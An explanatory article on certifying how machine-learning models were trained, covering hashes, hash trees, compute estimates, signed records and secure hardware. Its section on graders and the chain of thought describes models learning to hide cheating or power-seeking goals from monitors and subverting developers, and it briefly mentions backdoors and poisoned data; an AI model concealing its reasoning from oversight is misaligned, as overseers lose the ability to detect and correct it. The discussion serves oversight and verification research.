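# Training certification for machine-learning models

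## What a training certificate is

A training certificate is a checkable statement of which data, procedure and amount of computation a developer used to produce a particular machine-learning model. It describes how the model was trained rather than what the finished model does, which is what tests measure. Some questions about a model can be answered only by examining its training.

One such question is whether a model's training data contained the questions used to test it. Researchers compare language models by their scores on public benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with known answers), and a model can score well from memory if it was trained on those questions. Suppose a developer releases a language model with 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers, or weights, that training sets) and claims to have trained it only on a declared dataset that excludes a well-known public benchmark.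 Nobody outside the company observed the training. What could the developer provide that would let a sceptic check the claim?

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) built a similar case. They recorded training runs of language models with up to 2.02 billion parameters so that outsiders could look for undeclared data, including benchmark questions. This example uses round numbers. The declared dataset holds 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and the developer feeds it to the model a million tokens at a time.

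### From raw data to a released model

The developer first gathers text, much of it from the web, removes duplicates and junk, and decides how much of each kind to use. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents this for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its data and code along with its weights. The paper distinguishes the pool of cleaned text available to the team (9 trillion tokens for the main stage) from the mix the team trained on (about 6 trillion, and a mix may repeat parts of the pool). A loose declaration would confuse the two. Data preparation leaves behind source lists, filtering code and the mix itself.

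The weights also need starting values. A random-number generator normally supplies them, and the only record needed is the generator's code and its seed, the number that initializes it. But a developer can also start from an existing model, which carries over the effects of its earlier training. A training dataset that excludes the benchmark would prove little if the 2-billion-parameter model began as a copy of one already trained on that benchmark.

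Training proper is one operation, repeated a great many times. The program takes a batch of data, measures how badly the model predicts it, and computes the gradient, which gives for every weight the direction and rate at which the error changes when that weight changes. An optimizer turns the gradient into a small adjustment. Liu and Sharma write a single update as

(θᵢ₊₁, sᵢ₊₁) = f(θᵢ, sᵢ, dᵢ)

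where θ stands for the weights, d for the batch and s for the optimizer's state, the memory that the optimizer carries from one update to the next (usually running averages of earlier gradients). A hundred billion tokens at a million per batch make 100,000 updates. Each leaves a line or so in a log, with the current error and the settings, and the data-loading code and its seed fix which batch went in when. The old weights are gone as soon as the new ones overwrite them.

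The program periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and often of the optimizer's state. At four bytes per number, 2 billion weights take up 8 gigabytes, and Adam, a very common optimizer, stores two averages per weight, which take up another 16. Saving all 100,000 states would take 2.4 petabytes. Developers instead save roughly one in a thousand, which takes a manageable 2.4 terabytes, so the record of any real run has gaps.

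Several more stages follow this long first one, which is called pre-training. The Olmo 3 team then trained on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and after that on long documents. Next came post-training, which consisted of fine-tuning on example answers, tuning on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and the training signal comes from scoring them. Reinforcement learning creates part of its data during the run, so a complete record would have to include the generated answers and their scores. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) points out that one early protocol for proving training data does not apply to reinforcement learning runs.

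The last step is choosing which model to release. For its 32-billion-parameter model, the Olmo 3 team ran the second stage twice in parallel and merged the results, then ran each post-training stage several times with different settings. The released model is therefore one of several candidates, and there is a record of the rejected ones only if someone keeps one. The rejected candidates can matter because a developer who picks the best of twenty checkpoints by their benchmark score has let the benchmark influence the release, even if the training data contains none of it.

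Few developers publish all this. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) accompanies another release with checkpoints, data mixtures and code from every major stage, but for most widely used models, developers publish only the weights or nothing.

### Why the finished weights do not settle the matter

Someone who doubts that an ordinary program came from its published source code can compile the code again under controlled conditions and compare the two programs bit by bit. Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can Open Be Too Open?* that large language models have no practical equivalent. One reason is the cost of repeating the training. Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days to train on 1,024 high-end graphics processors. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost at $2.75 million, and the run was small by the standards of the largest companies. The other reason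 is that even an honest repetition ends in different weights, because graphics processors do not always add numbers in the same order, which changes the rounding, and the differences grow over many updates.

A deeper trouble is that one set of weights is compatible with many histories. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, give the crudest forgery: declare that the "random" starting weights happened to equal the final ones. No arithmetic on the final weights alone refutes this. Staring at them does not help much either, since nobody can yet read a model's behaviour off its weights in any general way, let alone its past. (Statistical tests do recover something, but they give likelihoods.)

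So outsiders rely on the developer's word, or what Choi and colleagues call "trust and reputation". *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) observed that model cards, the short documents in which developers describe their models, tend to make general and unverifiable claims about data, especially for the later stages of training. Even with a fully open model, whose users can search the data, read the code and approximately repeat part of the training, Zingg and colleagues stress that users still have to trust that the published weights came from the published data and code. Openness might deter cheating through the risk of being found out, but they doubt that it deters much where the chance of detection is low. They seem right, since a software company fears a mismatch between its code and its program because anybody can find it in an afternoon.

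### Claims, evidence and three kinds of certificate

Much of the vocabulary goes back to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), an April 2020 report with 59 authors from companies, universities and policy institutes. The report criticised AI companies for publishing plenty of ethical principles without giving outsiders any way to check whether they kept to them. Its remedy was the verifiable claim, a statement precise enough to be false that can be supported with evidence and arguments. It proposed ten mechanisms to support such claims. Third-party audits, audit trails (traceable logs of the steps in building and running a system), secure hardware and precise measurement of computing power bear directly on training. OpenAI, which employed several of the authors, said it would look to adopt some of the ten mechanisms. The narrower problem of proving how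 a given set of weights arose was formalised later, first in a 2021 scheme called proof-of-learning and then by Choi and colleagues, who defined it for training data.

In that literature, the prover is the party that makes the claim and supplies evidence for it, usually the developer. The verifier is whoever checks the claim, such as an auditor, a customer, a regulator or a foreign government. In the running example, the prover claims that a stated procedure, run on the declared dataset and nothing else, produced these exact weights, and that the dataset contains no item of the benchmark. The evidence might be logs, checkpoints or a cryptographic proof. An argument has to connect the evidence to the claim, because a log can be genuine but belong to another model. Choi and colleagues assume that the prover will lie, but only when it seems unlikely to be caught. They also let the verifier see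 the data and the weights and trust it to keep them secret, which is a large concession. Liu and Sharma want a certificate that a member of the public can check while learning little about the training method.

"Certification" has at least three meanings here, and they give quite different assurance. The first is a machine-checkable record, a file that a program accepts or rejects by fixed rules, no matter who runs it. Liu and Sharma's certificate is of this kind. The second is an auditor's signed opinion. Auditors examine documents, question staff and sign a conclusion, so a reader depends on their competence, their independence and what the company let them see. Brundage and colleagues mention a regulatory variant from other industries, in which a regulator grants a certificate of safety once it is satisfied by a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe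 enough). The third is a mark of conformity with a standard, which indicates that a product or an organisation meets a published list of requirements. Such a mark can confirm that a company keeps its training logs in good order without establishing that the logs for a particular model are true.

Robustness researchers use "certified training" differently, to mean training a model so that one can prove small changes to its inputs will not change its outputs.

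### Hashes, commitments and hash trees

Most machine-checkable certificates use a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string, 32 bytes for the common SHA-256. The same file always gives the same string, any change to the file gives a different one, and nobody knows a feasible way to find two files with the same hash. A certificate can therefore identify a model by the hash of its weights. But as *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) notes, any change to the weights breaks the match, so the certificate no longer identifies the model once a customer compresses or fine-tunes it.

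A commitment uses the same idea to fix a secret in advance. It is binding, meaning that the developer cannot later open it to a different value, and hiding, meaning that it reveals nothing about the value until it is opened (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025, *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*). A bare hash does not fully hide the value, because anyone who suspects that a file contains only a certain benchmark question can hash the question and compare. The developer therefore mixes in a random string before hashing. In practice, much of a commitment's value depends on when it is made. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the trainer must commit to the weights before the auditor picks the test sequences, and so cannot adjust the model to suit them.

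A hash tree lets the developer commit to many items at once and reveal them one at a time. For a dataset of eight documents, the developer hashes each document, then hashes the results in pairs to get four hashes, then two, then a single root, which it publishes. To show later that document 5 was in the dataset, it hands over document 5 and three hashes: that of document 6, the one covering documents 7 and 8, and the one covering documents 1 to 4. The verifier hashes document 5, combines the result with each of the three hashes in turn, and checks that the final hash matches the published root. The other seven documents stay private. With a million documents, the developer needs to hand over only 20 hashes for each document it reveals. Proving that a document is absent is harder, because the developer must show that no leaf of the tree contains it.

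An auditor could check the claim that none of the eight documents contains a benchmark question by choosing two at random and asking the developer to open them. If the claim is true, the developer always passes, a property called completeness. Soundness means that a false claim fails, except with a stated small probability. This check has weak soundness, because if one document is contaminated, the auditor has only a one in four chance of opening it. Opening all eight would always find the contaminated document, but it would also expose the whole dataset. Sampling works much better when many documents are contaminated. If one document in a hundred of a big dataset is contaminated, 500 random openings miss all of the contaminated ones less than 1% of the time.

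Unfortunately, a benchmark is small. A thousand questions of a hundred tokens each come to 100,000 tokens, which is a millionth of the declared dataset in the running example. They would fit inside one of the example's 100,000 training updates. Choi and colleagues concede more generally that a check using much less compute than the original training will almost certainly miss a lie about a few data points.

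The root proves which documents the developer committed to, but not that the developer trained on them. A company could publish the root of a clean dataset, train on a dirty one, and still open the commitment correctly every time. Linking the committed data to the committed weights takes evidence beyond hashes, and producing that evidence accounts for most of the difficulty and expense of training certificates.

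### Who wants one

Customers who pay someone else to train a model have the clearest reason to want a certificate. Balan and colleagues single out this case, in which the customer specifies the data, settings and procedure and receives a file of numbers. A contractor who skipped a third of the training to save money might deliver a model that is slightly worse in ways nobody notices for months.

Scientists want to know whether a better score came from a better method. Liu and Sharma complain about papers with undeclared interventions and baselines that nobody can compare, at a time when one conference, ICLR, received 60,000 submissions in a year. Because readers cannot rerun billion-parameter experiments, they would move the burden of proof to whoever did the training. Contamination can inflate scores and also mislead researchers about why a score improved. Ettinger and colleagues cite work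 on reinforcement learning in which spurious rewards helped as much as true ones, apparently because earlier training data had contained the evaluation.

Rights holders mostly care whether their work was excluded from training. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposed a public trust to license training data, raises the concern that a developer could train first on a privately scraped collection and then on the trust's, and show only the second part of the training. Developers may keep their data private to protect trade secrets. Zingg and colleagues also point to legal risk, since anyone can search a published dataset for copyrighted or personal material and sue. Such developers may prefer a certificate that establishes one fact about the training data and discloses nothing else.

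Regulators want to know what a model was trained on partly so that they can choose what else to test. If the data included texts on writing software exploits, for example, an auditor knows to test whether the model can write them. This works only if the developer's list of training data is accurate. A regulator could in principle check the list by retraining every model, but Choi and colleagues estimate that the regulator would then spend as much on computing as all the developers combined.

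Rival states are the hardest parties for a training certificate to satisfy. An arms-control agreement has no outside enforcer, as Brundage and colleagues explain, and a government that suspects the other side of cheating has a reason to cheat first. Evidence of compliance with limits on training would have to hold up against a national intelligence service that controls the data centre, without revealing the model. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a May meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers on this sort of evidence, reports that participants gave considerable attention to the simpler problem of proving which model a company is running. It lists assurance about training, such as evidence for claims about the amount of computation used, among the directions for future research.

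## Which claims about training can be checked

Different claims about training need different amounts of evidence. One hash is enough to identify a released file of weights. Showing that no benchmark question influenced those weights requires evidence about every update since training began, and even a complete training record is not enough to show that the model is safe.

Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, offer one published list of claims. Companies assemble language-model systems from weights, datasets and software packages that they download from third parties, and any of these may be malicious. This short position paper proposes a gate that admits, quarantines or blocks each file, depending on the claims that come with it. Six of the claims describe training:

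- data lineage: which datasets, in which versions, and how the training program sampled from them
- code lineage: the training scripts and configuration, down to the exact revision
- environment: the software libraries and system image
- hyperparameters: the optimizer, learning-rate schedule, batch size and random seeds
- compute context: the type of accelerator chip and the versions of its drivers and tools
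- run metadata: start and end times, a checksum of the logs, and hashes of the files that the run produced

Ordinary software-signing tools tie these claims to the hash of the finished file, so nobody can present them as describing a different file. Six more claims are about release, including the file's format and whether it contains executable code.

A training program can record all six training claims automatically as it runs, so they take little effort to produce. But they omit much of what customers and regulators want to know. Compute context covers the kind of chip but not the number of chips or operations. Data lineage covers the data that went in but not what was left out. Tan and colleagues also accept that integrity checks cannot rule out a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a rare trigger sets off. The paper includes a plan for testing the gate but no results.

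The table covers a wider set of claims.

| Claim | What the developer has to record | What the verifier has to see | What stays on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| These weights descend from this starting point | Hash of the released file; seed or parent model; every merge and later stage | The weights, and the seed or the parent's certificate | The parent's history, if it has no certificate |
| Training used this data | Hash of each batch, tied to the update that consumed it | The item, its place in the commitment, and evidence that the update took place | That the update had a real effect on the model |
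| Training did not use this data | Every batch of every update, back to the starting weights | All the data, or hashes detailed enough to search | That no update is missing and no reworded copy slipped in |
| Training followed this procedure | Code, settings, seeds, software versions, manual interventions | The code, and enough checkpoints to repeat some steps | The steps that nobody repeated; how the developer chose the release |
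| Training took this much computation | Parameters; tokens processed and generated; chip-hours | The logs, plus billing or meter records from someone else | That no chips or runs are missing from the record |
| The developer kept this rule throughout | Every event to which the rule applies, with its inputs | A searchable log of those events, and the code behind them | That the log is complete |
| The data was lawful, or harmless | Sources, licences, filter versions and filter scores | The data or a sample of it, and the filter | Legal judgement; the filter's mistakes |
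| The model is safe | No training record is enough | The model itself, and tests of it | Most of the step from history to behaviour |

### Weights and their ancestry

Anyone who has a model's file can hash it, but a customer who reaches the model only over the internet must rely on the company that runs it. Checking a model's ancestry requires more than a hash. In Liu and Sharma's scheme, the verifier has the complete starting weights and optimizer state, so someone other than the developer can inspect them. If the model began as a copy of another, the certificate covers only the training done after the copy was made.

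A model can also descend from another through its training data. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, points out that OpenAI sometimes trains models on the outputs of earlier ones. A model that starts from random weights can still pick up habits or benchmark answers from a predecessor that generated part of its training data. A useful lineage claim would therefore name the models that supplied data as well as those that supplied weights.

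### Data that went in and data that stayed out

A developer can show that training used a particular document by identifying one batch that contained it and the update that used it. Showing that training did not use the document requires accounting for every batch. In the running example, the developer would have to account for all 100,000 updates and provide evidence that there were no others.

Random checks are also much better at detecting skipped training than hidden benchmark data. If a contractor skipped a third of the updates, checking 20 at random would have about a 99.97% chance, or 1 − (2/3)²⁰, of finding at least one that was skipped. If a developer put the whole benchmark into one of the 100,000 updates, the same check would have a 0.02% chance of finding it.

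A developer could truthfully claim to have trained on a document even if the learning rate was set so close to zero that the weights hardly moved. A customer who pays for training on certain data should therefore also ask for the settings used in those updates.

A sorted hash tree helps a little in proving that a document is absent from the dataset. If the developer sorts the documents by hash before building the tree, they can prove that a document is missing by showing the two neighbouring leaves between which its hash would fall. The verifier also needs assurance that the order is right and, as with any hash tree, the proof covers only the committed dataset.

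Liu and Sharma go further by recording two hashes of the data at every update. An ordinary cryptographic hash fixes the batch, and a rolling hash, which a program can update with little computation as it moves along a text, lets a verifier look for a fragment inside a longer document. A verifier with the finished weights and the certificate can then check that a given evaluation set stayed out of training. Certifying the training data also requires access to that data. Neither check is possible for a model that outsiders can only query.

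All of these checks look for exact text, so they can miss rewordings. For example, the question "A train covers 150 kilometres in 2 hours. What is its average speed?" might appear on a web page as "How fast, on average, does a train go if it needs two hours for 150 km?" A model trained on the second version has in effect been trained on the first, but the two have no long run of words in common. A German translation would share little besides the numbers. Even an extra space changes the hash, and the hash of a near-copy is no closer to the original's than the hash of an unrelated text.

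Stripping out punctuation and capital letters before hashing fixes the extra space. Finding paraphrases and translations requires comparing meaning, usually with a language model that turns each text into a list of numbers and scores how close two lists are. Somebody has to choose the cut-off for that score. A cut-off that is too strict misses translations, while one that is too loose counts every textbook with a train problem as contaminated. The verifier also has to see the text or trust whoever ran the comparison.

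A developer can make claims precise enough for a program to check, such as "No training document shares 50 consecutive tokens with any benchmark question" or "No training document scored above 0.9 against any benchmark question under this comparison program." A certificate worded "The data is free of the benchmark" is ambiguous, because it could mean either of these or something much stronger.

Searchable hashes also bring back the legal risk of publishing the data, because anyone who can test for a benchmark question can also test for a page of a novel. A developer might therefore refuse to publish the hashes, or let only a chosen auditor search them.

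It is harder to certify that the data was lawful or harmless than that it was present. A developer can record the source and licence of each document, and a verifier can confirm that every licence is on an approved list. But people upload other people's work under licences they have no right to grant, and a court may rule on the copying years after the training ended. The developer also has to replace the claim of harmlessness with a narrower one, such as "this filter scored every document below this threshold". Anyone with the data and the filter can repeat that check, but it would still miss a set of ordinary-looking documents planted to create a backdoor.

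### The computation spent

A common rule of thumb for the amount of computation in a training run is

C = 6ND

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of tokens processed and C the number of arithmetic operations. To make a prediction, the program multiplies each weight by a number and adds the result to a running sum, which takes two operations per weight per token. Computing the gradient takes about four more, because the program has to work out how the error depends on the weights and also on the intermediate values that pass between the model's layers.

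For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, this gives

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). This model is below that threshold and would cross it if trained on about 24 trillion tokens.

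A verifier with the weights can count the parameters, N, but cannot read the number of training tokens from the file. A developer who trained on 30 trillion tokens and declared 15 trillion would halve the formula's estimate of training compute, and nothing in the formula would expose the false figure. Chip-hours give only a loose upper limit on compute. At a peak of roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second each, the 1,024 processors behind Olmo 3's 56-day run could have done at most about 5 × 10²⁴ operations, while the formula gives a little over 10²⁴ for 32 billion parameters and about 6 trillion tokens. A gap of that size is normal because processors spend much of their time waiting for data, but it is also big enough to hide a second run.

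Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on figures that developers report themselves. None has an independent technical way to check those figures or confirm that developers disclosed every relevant training run. Cloud companies' billing records could already help, but each company's records cover only its own business. Some chips have built-in counters of operations, but manufacturers designed them for debugging, not to resist cheating by the chip's owner.

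The formula also leaves things out, above all in reinforcement learning. There the model first generates attempts, which costs about 2N operations per token before any training happens. If a second model grades the attempts, reading them costs another two operations per token for each of the grader's parameters. Suppose the 70-billion-parameter model generates 6 trillion tokens during reinforcement learning, trains on all of them, and has a grader of its own size. (In its review, Redwood Research guesses that one recent OpenAI run might have involved ten trillion tokens, but only the company knows.)

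| Part of the work | Operations |
|---|---|
| Pre-training on 15 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Reinforcement-learning updates on 6 trillion tokens | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Generating those tokens | 0.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Grading them | 0.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Total | 10.5 × 10²⁴ |

The formula gives 8.8 × 10²⁴ operations for the pre-training and the updates, which is below the EU's threshold. Including generation and grading puts the total above it. The undercount grows when the developer discards attempts. If only one attempt in four is used in an update, generating the attempts takes more computation than training on them. A claim about computation therefore has to specify which operations are counted, and the record has to include tokens that the model generated but was not trained on.

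### A rule kept throughout: graders and the chain of thought

Some claims are that the developer never broke a particular rule during training. A current example involves the chain of thought, the working that a reasoning model writes out before it answers. Developers monitor this text because a model that intends to cheat on a task may write down that intention. During reinforcement learning, an automated grader, often another language model, scores each attempt. If the grader sees the chain of thought, it may mark down attempts that mention cheating, and the model may learn to keep cheating without mentioning it.

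OpenAI recommended in September 2026 that automated graders should not be able to see this reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The recommendation appears in OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which the company presents as initial guidelines that it expects to revise. The guidelines are not evidence that any particular training run followed them.

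Both OpenAI and Anthropic have accidentally broken the rule against exposing a model's chain of thought to the training signal. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic did so in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. It was at least the company's second independent incident. At OpenAI, graders had access to the chain of thought in part of the reinforcement learning for several recent models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the company used the affected grader in 1.5% of trajectories (complete attempts at a task). Redwood Research, which saw a draft of OpenAI's account, says OpenAI discovered the problem by scanning past training runs with an automatic detector it had built.

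OpenAI investigated whether the lapse had done any damage. Access to the chain of thought made no easily measurable difference to the graders' scores, and the models' scores on a test of monitorability stayed fairly constant over the affected stages. Redwood mostly agreed and judged that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the lapse would otherwise have caused.

The remaining concern is very small effects. Redwood imagines a model that mentions power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and a grader that punishes the model only in those cases. That would be about 15 attempts in a million over the whole run (the review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of a multiplication error). Redwood thinks even this much pressure could plausibly teach a model to keep quiet about such goals, because reinforcement learning on frontier models is so extensive.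 If so, a claim that such punishment hardly ever happened is much weaker than a claim that it never did.

Redwood also asked how much of OpenAI's case depended on trust. The argument depends heavily on how much computation the reinforcement learning used, which OpenAI withheld as commercially sensitive. Redwood thought the account would be "absolutely not convincing" to a reader who assumed that the company had selected its evidence to reassure people. A training certificate has to convince similarly suspicious readers.

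To support the claim that no automated grader saw the chain of thought in a given run, a developer would have to keep:

- the full transcript of every attempt, with the chain of thought marked off from the answer
- the exact input that every grader received for every attempt, and the score it returned
- every version of the code and prompts that assembled those inputs, with the dates of use
- the calculation that turned scores, penalties and bonuses into a reward
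- the link from each reward to the update that used it
- a list of all the reinforcement-learning runs behind the released weights, including restarted and merged ones

According to The Indian Express, OpenAI's guidelines also recommend keeping agents' transcripts in write-once storage, which prevents later editing. That would secure the first item, but a transcript of what the model wrote does not show what the grader read.

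Checking whether a grader saw the chain of thought is easier than searching for benchmark questions, provided the auditor has the grader's inputs. A grader that sees the chain of thought will normally receive it word for word, so a program can search the inputs for passages from it. The auditor can also check a random sample of attempts. If a lapse affects 1.5% of attempts, a sample of 300 will miss it only about 1% of the time, and a sample that size will almost never miss a lapse affecting 8%. An outside auditor with the right logs could have caught either company's mistake in an afternoon. Redwood could not tell whether OpenAI's 1.5% referred to all of the reinforcement learning or only part of it, and an auditor would need to know that before drawing the sample. Finding a lapse that affects one attempt in a million would require searching the entire log, and the result would be reliable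 only if the log were complete.

The wording of the rule also matters. Training can put pressure on the chain of thought even if no grader is shown the text, for example when a grader receives a summary of it or a program subtracts points when it is too long. An engineer might also read chains of thought to decide which attempts to reuse as examples for the next model. And a model sometimes repeats its reasoning in its answer, where every grader can see it. A certificate would need to specify in advance whether the rule allows each of these cases.

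Even a perfect record of compliance would not show that the chain of thought reliably reflects what the model is doing. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined two indirect indicators: how well a model reasons without writing anything out, and how far it can control what it writes. Better pre-training and some architecture changes improved unwritten reasoning, while reinforcement learning and model-generated data could increase control over what the model writes. The researchers call both indicators imperfect but expect monitoring to get harder as models improve. Redwood likewise suspects that training on earlier models' outputs may matter more than the small amount of accidental grading. Developers therefore have to measure monitorability directly, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company does so during training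 and before deployment.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, wants developers to support a broader claim, that training did not reward the model for subverting its developers. This is the first of four claims in *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026). A search for copied text cannot settle it. Someone has to examine the tasks and rewards and judge what they encouraged, which takes wide access. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's promise to show Apollo selected checkpoints, relevant training data and records of interventions in training. Apollo's other three claims are about how the finished model behaves and whether anyone would notice its subversive reasoning, so training records alone cannot support them.

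## Signed records and secure hardware

The easiest evidence of training to produce is a record that software makes while the job runs, signed and tied to the exact bytes of the finished model. As Red Hat Research's *AI BOM for Compliance and Security* points out, training is the only time developers can reliably capture many of the facts auditors want, such as the characteristics of the data and changes made along the way.

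### How a signed record works

For the 2-billion-parameter model of the running example, the steps would be:

1. Before training, a program hashes every input: the data files, the code, the settings, the starting weights and the container image (a frozen copy of the software environment).
2. The training job runs.
3. The program hashes the outputs, chiefly the 8-gigabyte file of weights and the logs.
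4. It lists all these hashes in a short statement and signs the statement with a private key.
5. Before using the model, a customer hashes the downloaded file, looks for that hash in the statement, checks the signature with the matching public key, and compares the listed inputs with what the developer promised.

Hashing takes very little time compared with training. At a gigabyte per second, hashing the weights takes 8 seconds, and hashing 100 billion tokens of text (roughly 400 gigabytes) takes about seven minutes. The training itself would take days on a machine with eight top-end processors.

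Developers can use existing formats from ordinary software for signed training records. In-toto is an open framework for recording the steps that produced a piece of software, and Sigstore is a widely used system for signing the result. *Sentry* (2025), which adapts them to machine learning, describes a file with three layers. The innermost is an in-toto statement that lists the files it covers and their hashes. An envelope around it adds the signature, and an outer bundle adds what a verifier needs to check that signature, such as a public key or a chain of certificates. Claims about how the files were produced go in a part of the statement called the predicate, where Tan and colleagues put their six training claims.

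An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a model's ingredients. The idea comes from software, where such lists let a company quickly find which of its products contain a faulty component. CycloneDX and SPDX, two standard formats for the software lists, now have fields for models and datasets. But Red Hat Research Quarterly reports that no AI version has been broadly adopted except in draft, and that most users could not check whether a list matched what the developer shipped.

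A record is also useless if nobody checks it, a problem Tan and colleagues' gate addresses. In their worked example, a team downloads a checkpoint that has no signing identity and is in a file format that can run code when loaded. The gate scans the embedded scripts, quarantines the file, and logs what is missing and how to fix it, such as by repackaging the model in a safer format. A company with an isolated test machine can also load the file there and block it if it tries to contact the internet. The planned tests would time the hashing, scanning and signature checks, and count how often the gate stops harmless files. These false alarms may well matter more than the delay, since staff who face them every day will start asking for exceptions.

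### A neutral party to make the record

A developer who runs the recording program can cheat by giving it one dataset to hash and training on another. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a training platform whose operator does the recording instead, acting as a neutral observer. Developers submit a dataset, a model and some settings through a restricted interface, and cannot run their own code. The platform trains the model in an isolated container, hashes the inputs and outputs, and produces an in-toto record and a signed CycloneDX bill of materials.

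Vandendriessche and colleagues measured how long it took to make the record on a single computer with a consumer graphics card. It took between 0.35 and 0.39 seconds, however long the training lasted. That added 3% to the shortest job (13 seconds) and less than 0.2% to the longest (just under four minutes). They also report that the platform reliably detects altered files, as any system that compares hashes should.

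The prototype accepts only classification and regression jobs in TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because a user who could run arbitrary code could also falsify the record. Frontier developers change their training code constantly and would be unlikely to accept this restriction. Anyone relying on the records must also trust the operator, who holds the one key that signs them all. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer-protection agency could back such a platform, and that special hardware should guard the key. They acknowledge that a flaw that let an attacker break out of the container would defeat the record, and that a poisoned dataset in a valid format would pass.

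### What a signature leaves open

A valid signature shows who signed a statement and that nobody has changed it since. The statement can still be false.

*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) identifies quantization, which compresses a model by storing each weight in fewer bits, as a common reason that the model people run differs from the one its developer signed. Many people who run open models on their own computers use a compressed copy, often made by a third party. The original developer's signature does not cover that copy. The third party can sign it, but that signature would be equally valid if the third party had inserted a backdoor.

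Compression is a much shorter computation than training, so an outsider could in principle repeat it and compare the files bit by bit. Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded collections of models in one popular compressed format, of which 198 contained usable files. None came with a full record of the inputs to the compression, and the file format has no field for the software environment used. For four collections that disclosed more than most, Liu and Tsai could not reproduce any of the main compressed files from the published information alone. When they supplied two missing details, a compiler setting and the exact compression recipe, they reproduced seven of eight target files on ordinary server processors.

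Better records would therefore make compression much easier to check, because anyone can redo it. Outsiders can't practically check a whole training run this way. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that current approaches have no efficient way to bind a signed statement about data to the model trained on it. Secure hardware partly addresses this problem by showing which program computed the hashes and did the training.

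### Measured boot and AICert

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a small security component found in most servers. It has a set of registers that record what software the machine has loaded. As the server starts, each piece of software hashes the next before handing over control: the firmware hashes the boot loader, the boot loader hashes the operating system, and so on. This is called measured boot. Each new hash m changes a register r by the rule

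r_new = H(r_old ‖ m)

where H is a hash function and ‖ joins two strings end to end. Software can add to these boot registers but cannot set them to a chosen value. Someone who loads an altered operating system therefore cannot later restore the value that the genuine one would have produced. On request, the TPM signs the current register values with a key that stays inside it. The signed list is called a quote.

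AICert applies this to fine-tuning. The startup Mithril Security built it with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) presented it as a proof of concept. According to Mithril Security's *AICert tech overview*, the tool starts a virtual machine in Microsoft's Azure cloud from a fixed, public system image, and the boot process fills the registers. The tool then hashes the inputs into register 14, fine-tunes the model with a standard open-source program, and hashes the finished weights into register 8. Finally, it requests a quote, which becomes part of the certificate.

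A customer's software compares the boot registers with the known values for the public image. If they match, the customer knows that a program open to inspection hashed the data and then trained on the same data. This prevents the developer from naming one dataset and using another, which a signed record alone would allow. The certificate also gives an amount of computation. Mithril Security's *Attestation with Trusted Platform Modules* explains that this figure is whatever the training software reports, which is more convincing than a number the developer types in, as long as the software is sound.

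Aguirre and Millet claim more than this, writing that a verifier could confirm that the fine-tuning used no copyrighted data and introduced no backdoors. Mithril Security's more careful technical overview correctly says that AICert certifies only that particular code ran on particular data, and that someone has to examine the code and data separately. Some of the hashes are also weak, because the documentation has users check some inputs with SHA-1, an older hash function. In 2017, researchers made two different files with the same SHA-1 hash, so a dishonest developer might prepare a harmless file to show and a different one to train on.

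The prototype covers only fine-tuning and works only on Azure with data publicly available online. No third party had audited it when Aguirre and Millet wrote, and they give no figure for its cost. In August 2025, when the prototype was still under development, RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* warned against using it in production.

AICert also requires complete trust in the cloud provider, whose own systems supply the virtual TPM. Measured boot records what the machine loaded but doesn't protect the program afterwards, so an administrator with write access to the machine's memory could change the weights partway through the job without altering the boot registers.

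### Trusted execution environments and Laminator

A trusted execution environment solves that problem. It is a protected area of a processor that isolates a computation from everyone else using the machine, including the machine's owner. The processor encrypts data before writing it to memory and decrypts it only to compute with it. It can also sign an attestation, a statement of which program it loaded and what result that program gave.

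*LAMINATOR* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) uses secure hardware to make model cards that a verifier can check. It runs in protected areas of Intel's SGX called enclaves. The training enclave hashes the dataset, trains the model and hashes the result. It then obtains a quote that ties together the hashes of the data, the model's architecture, the training settings and the finished weights. The quote also contains a hash of the enclave's program, so a verifier can reject quotes from unapproved programs.

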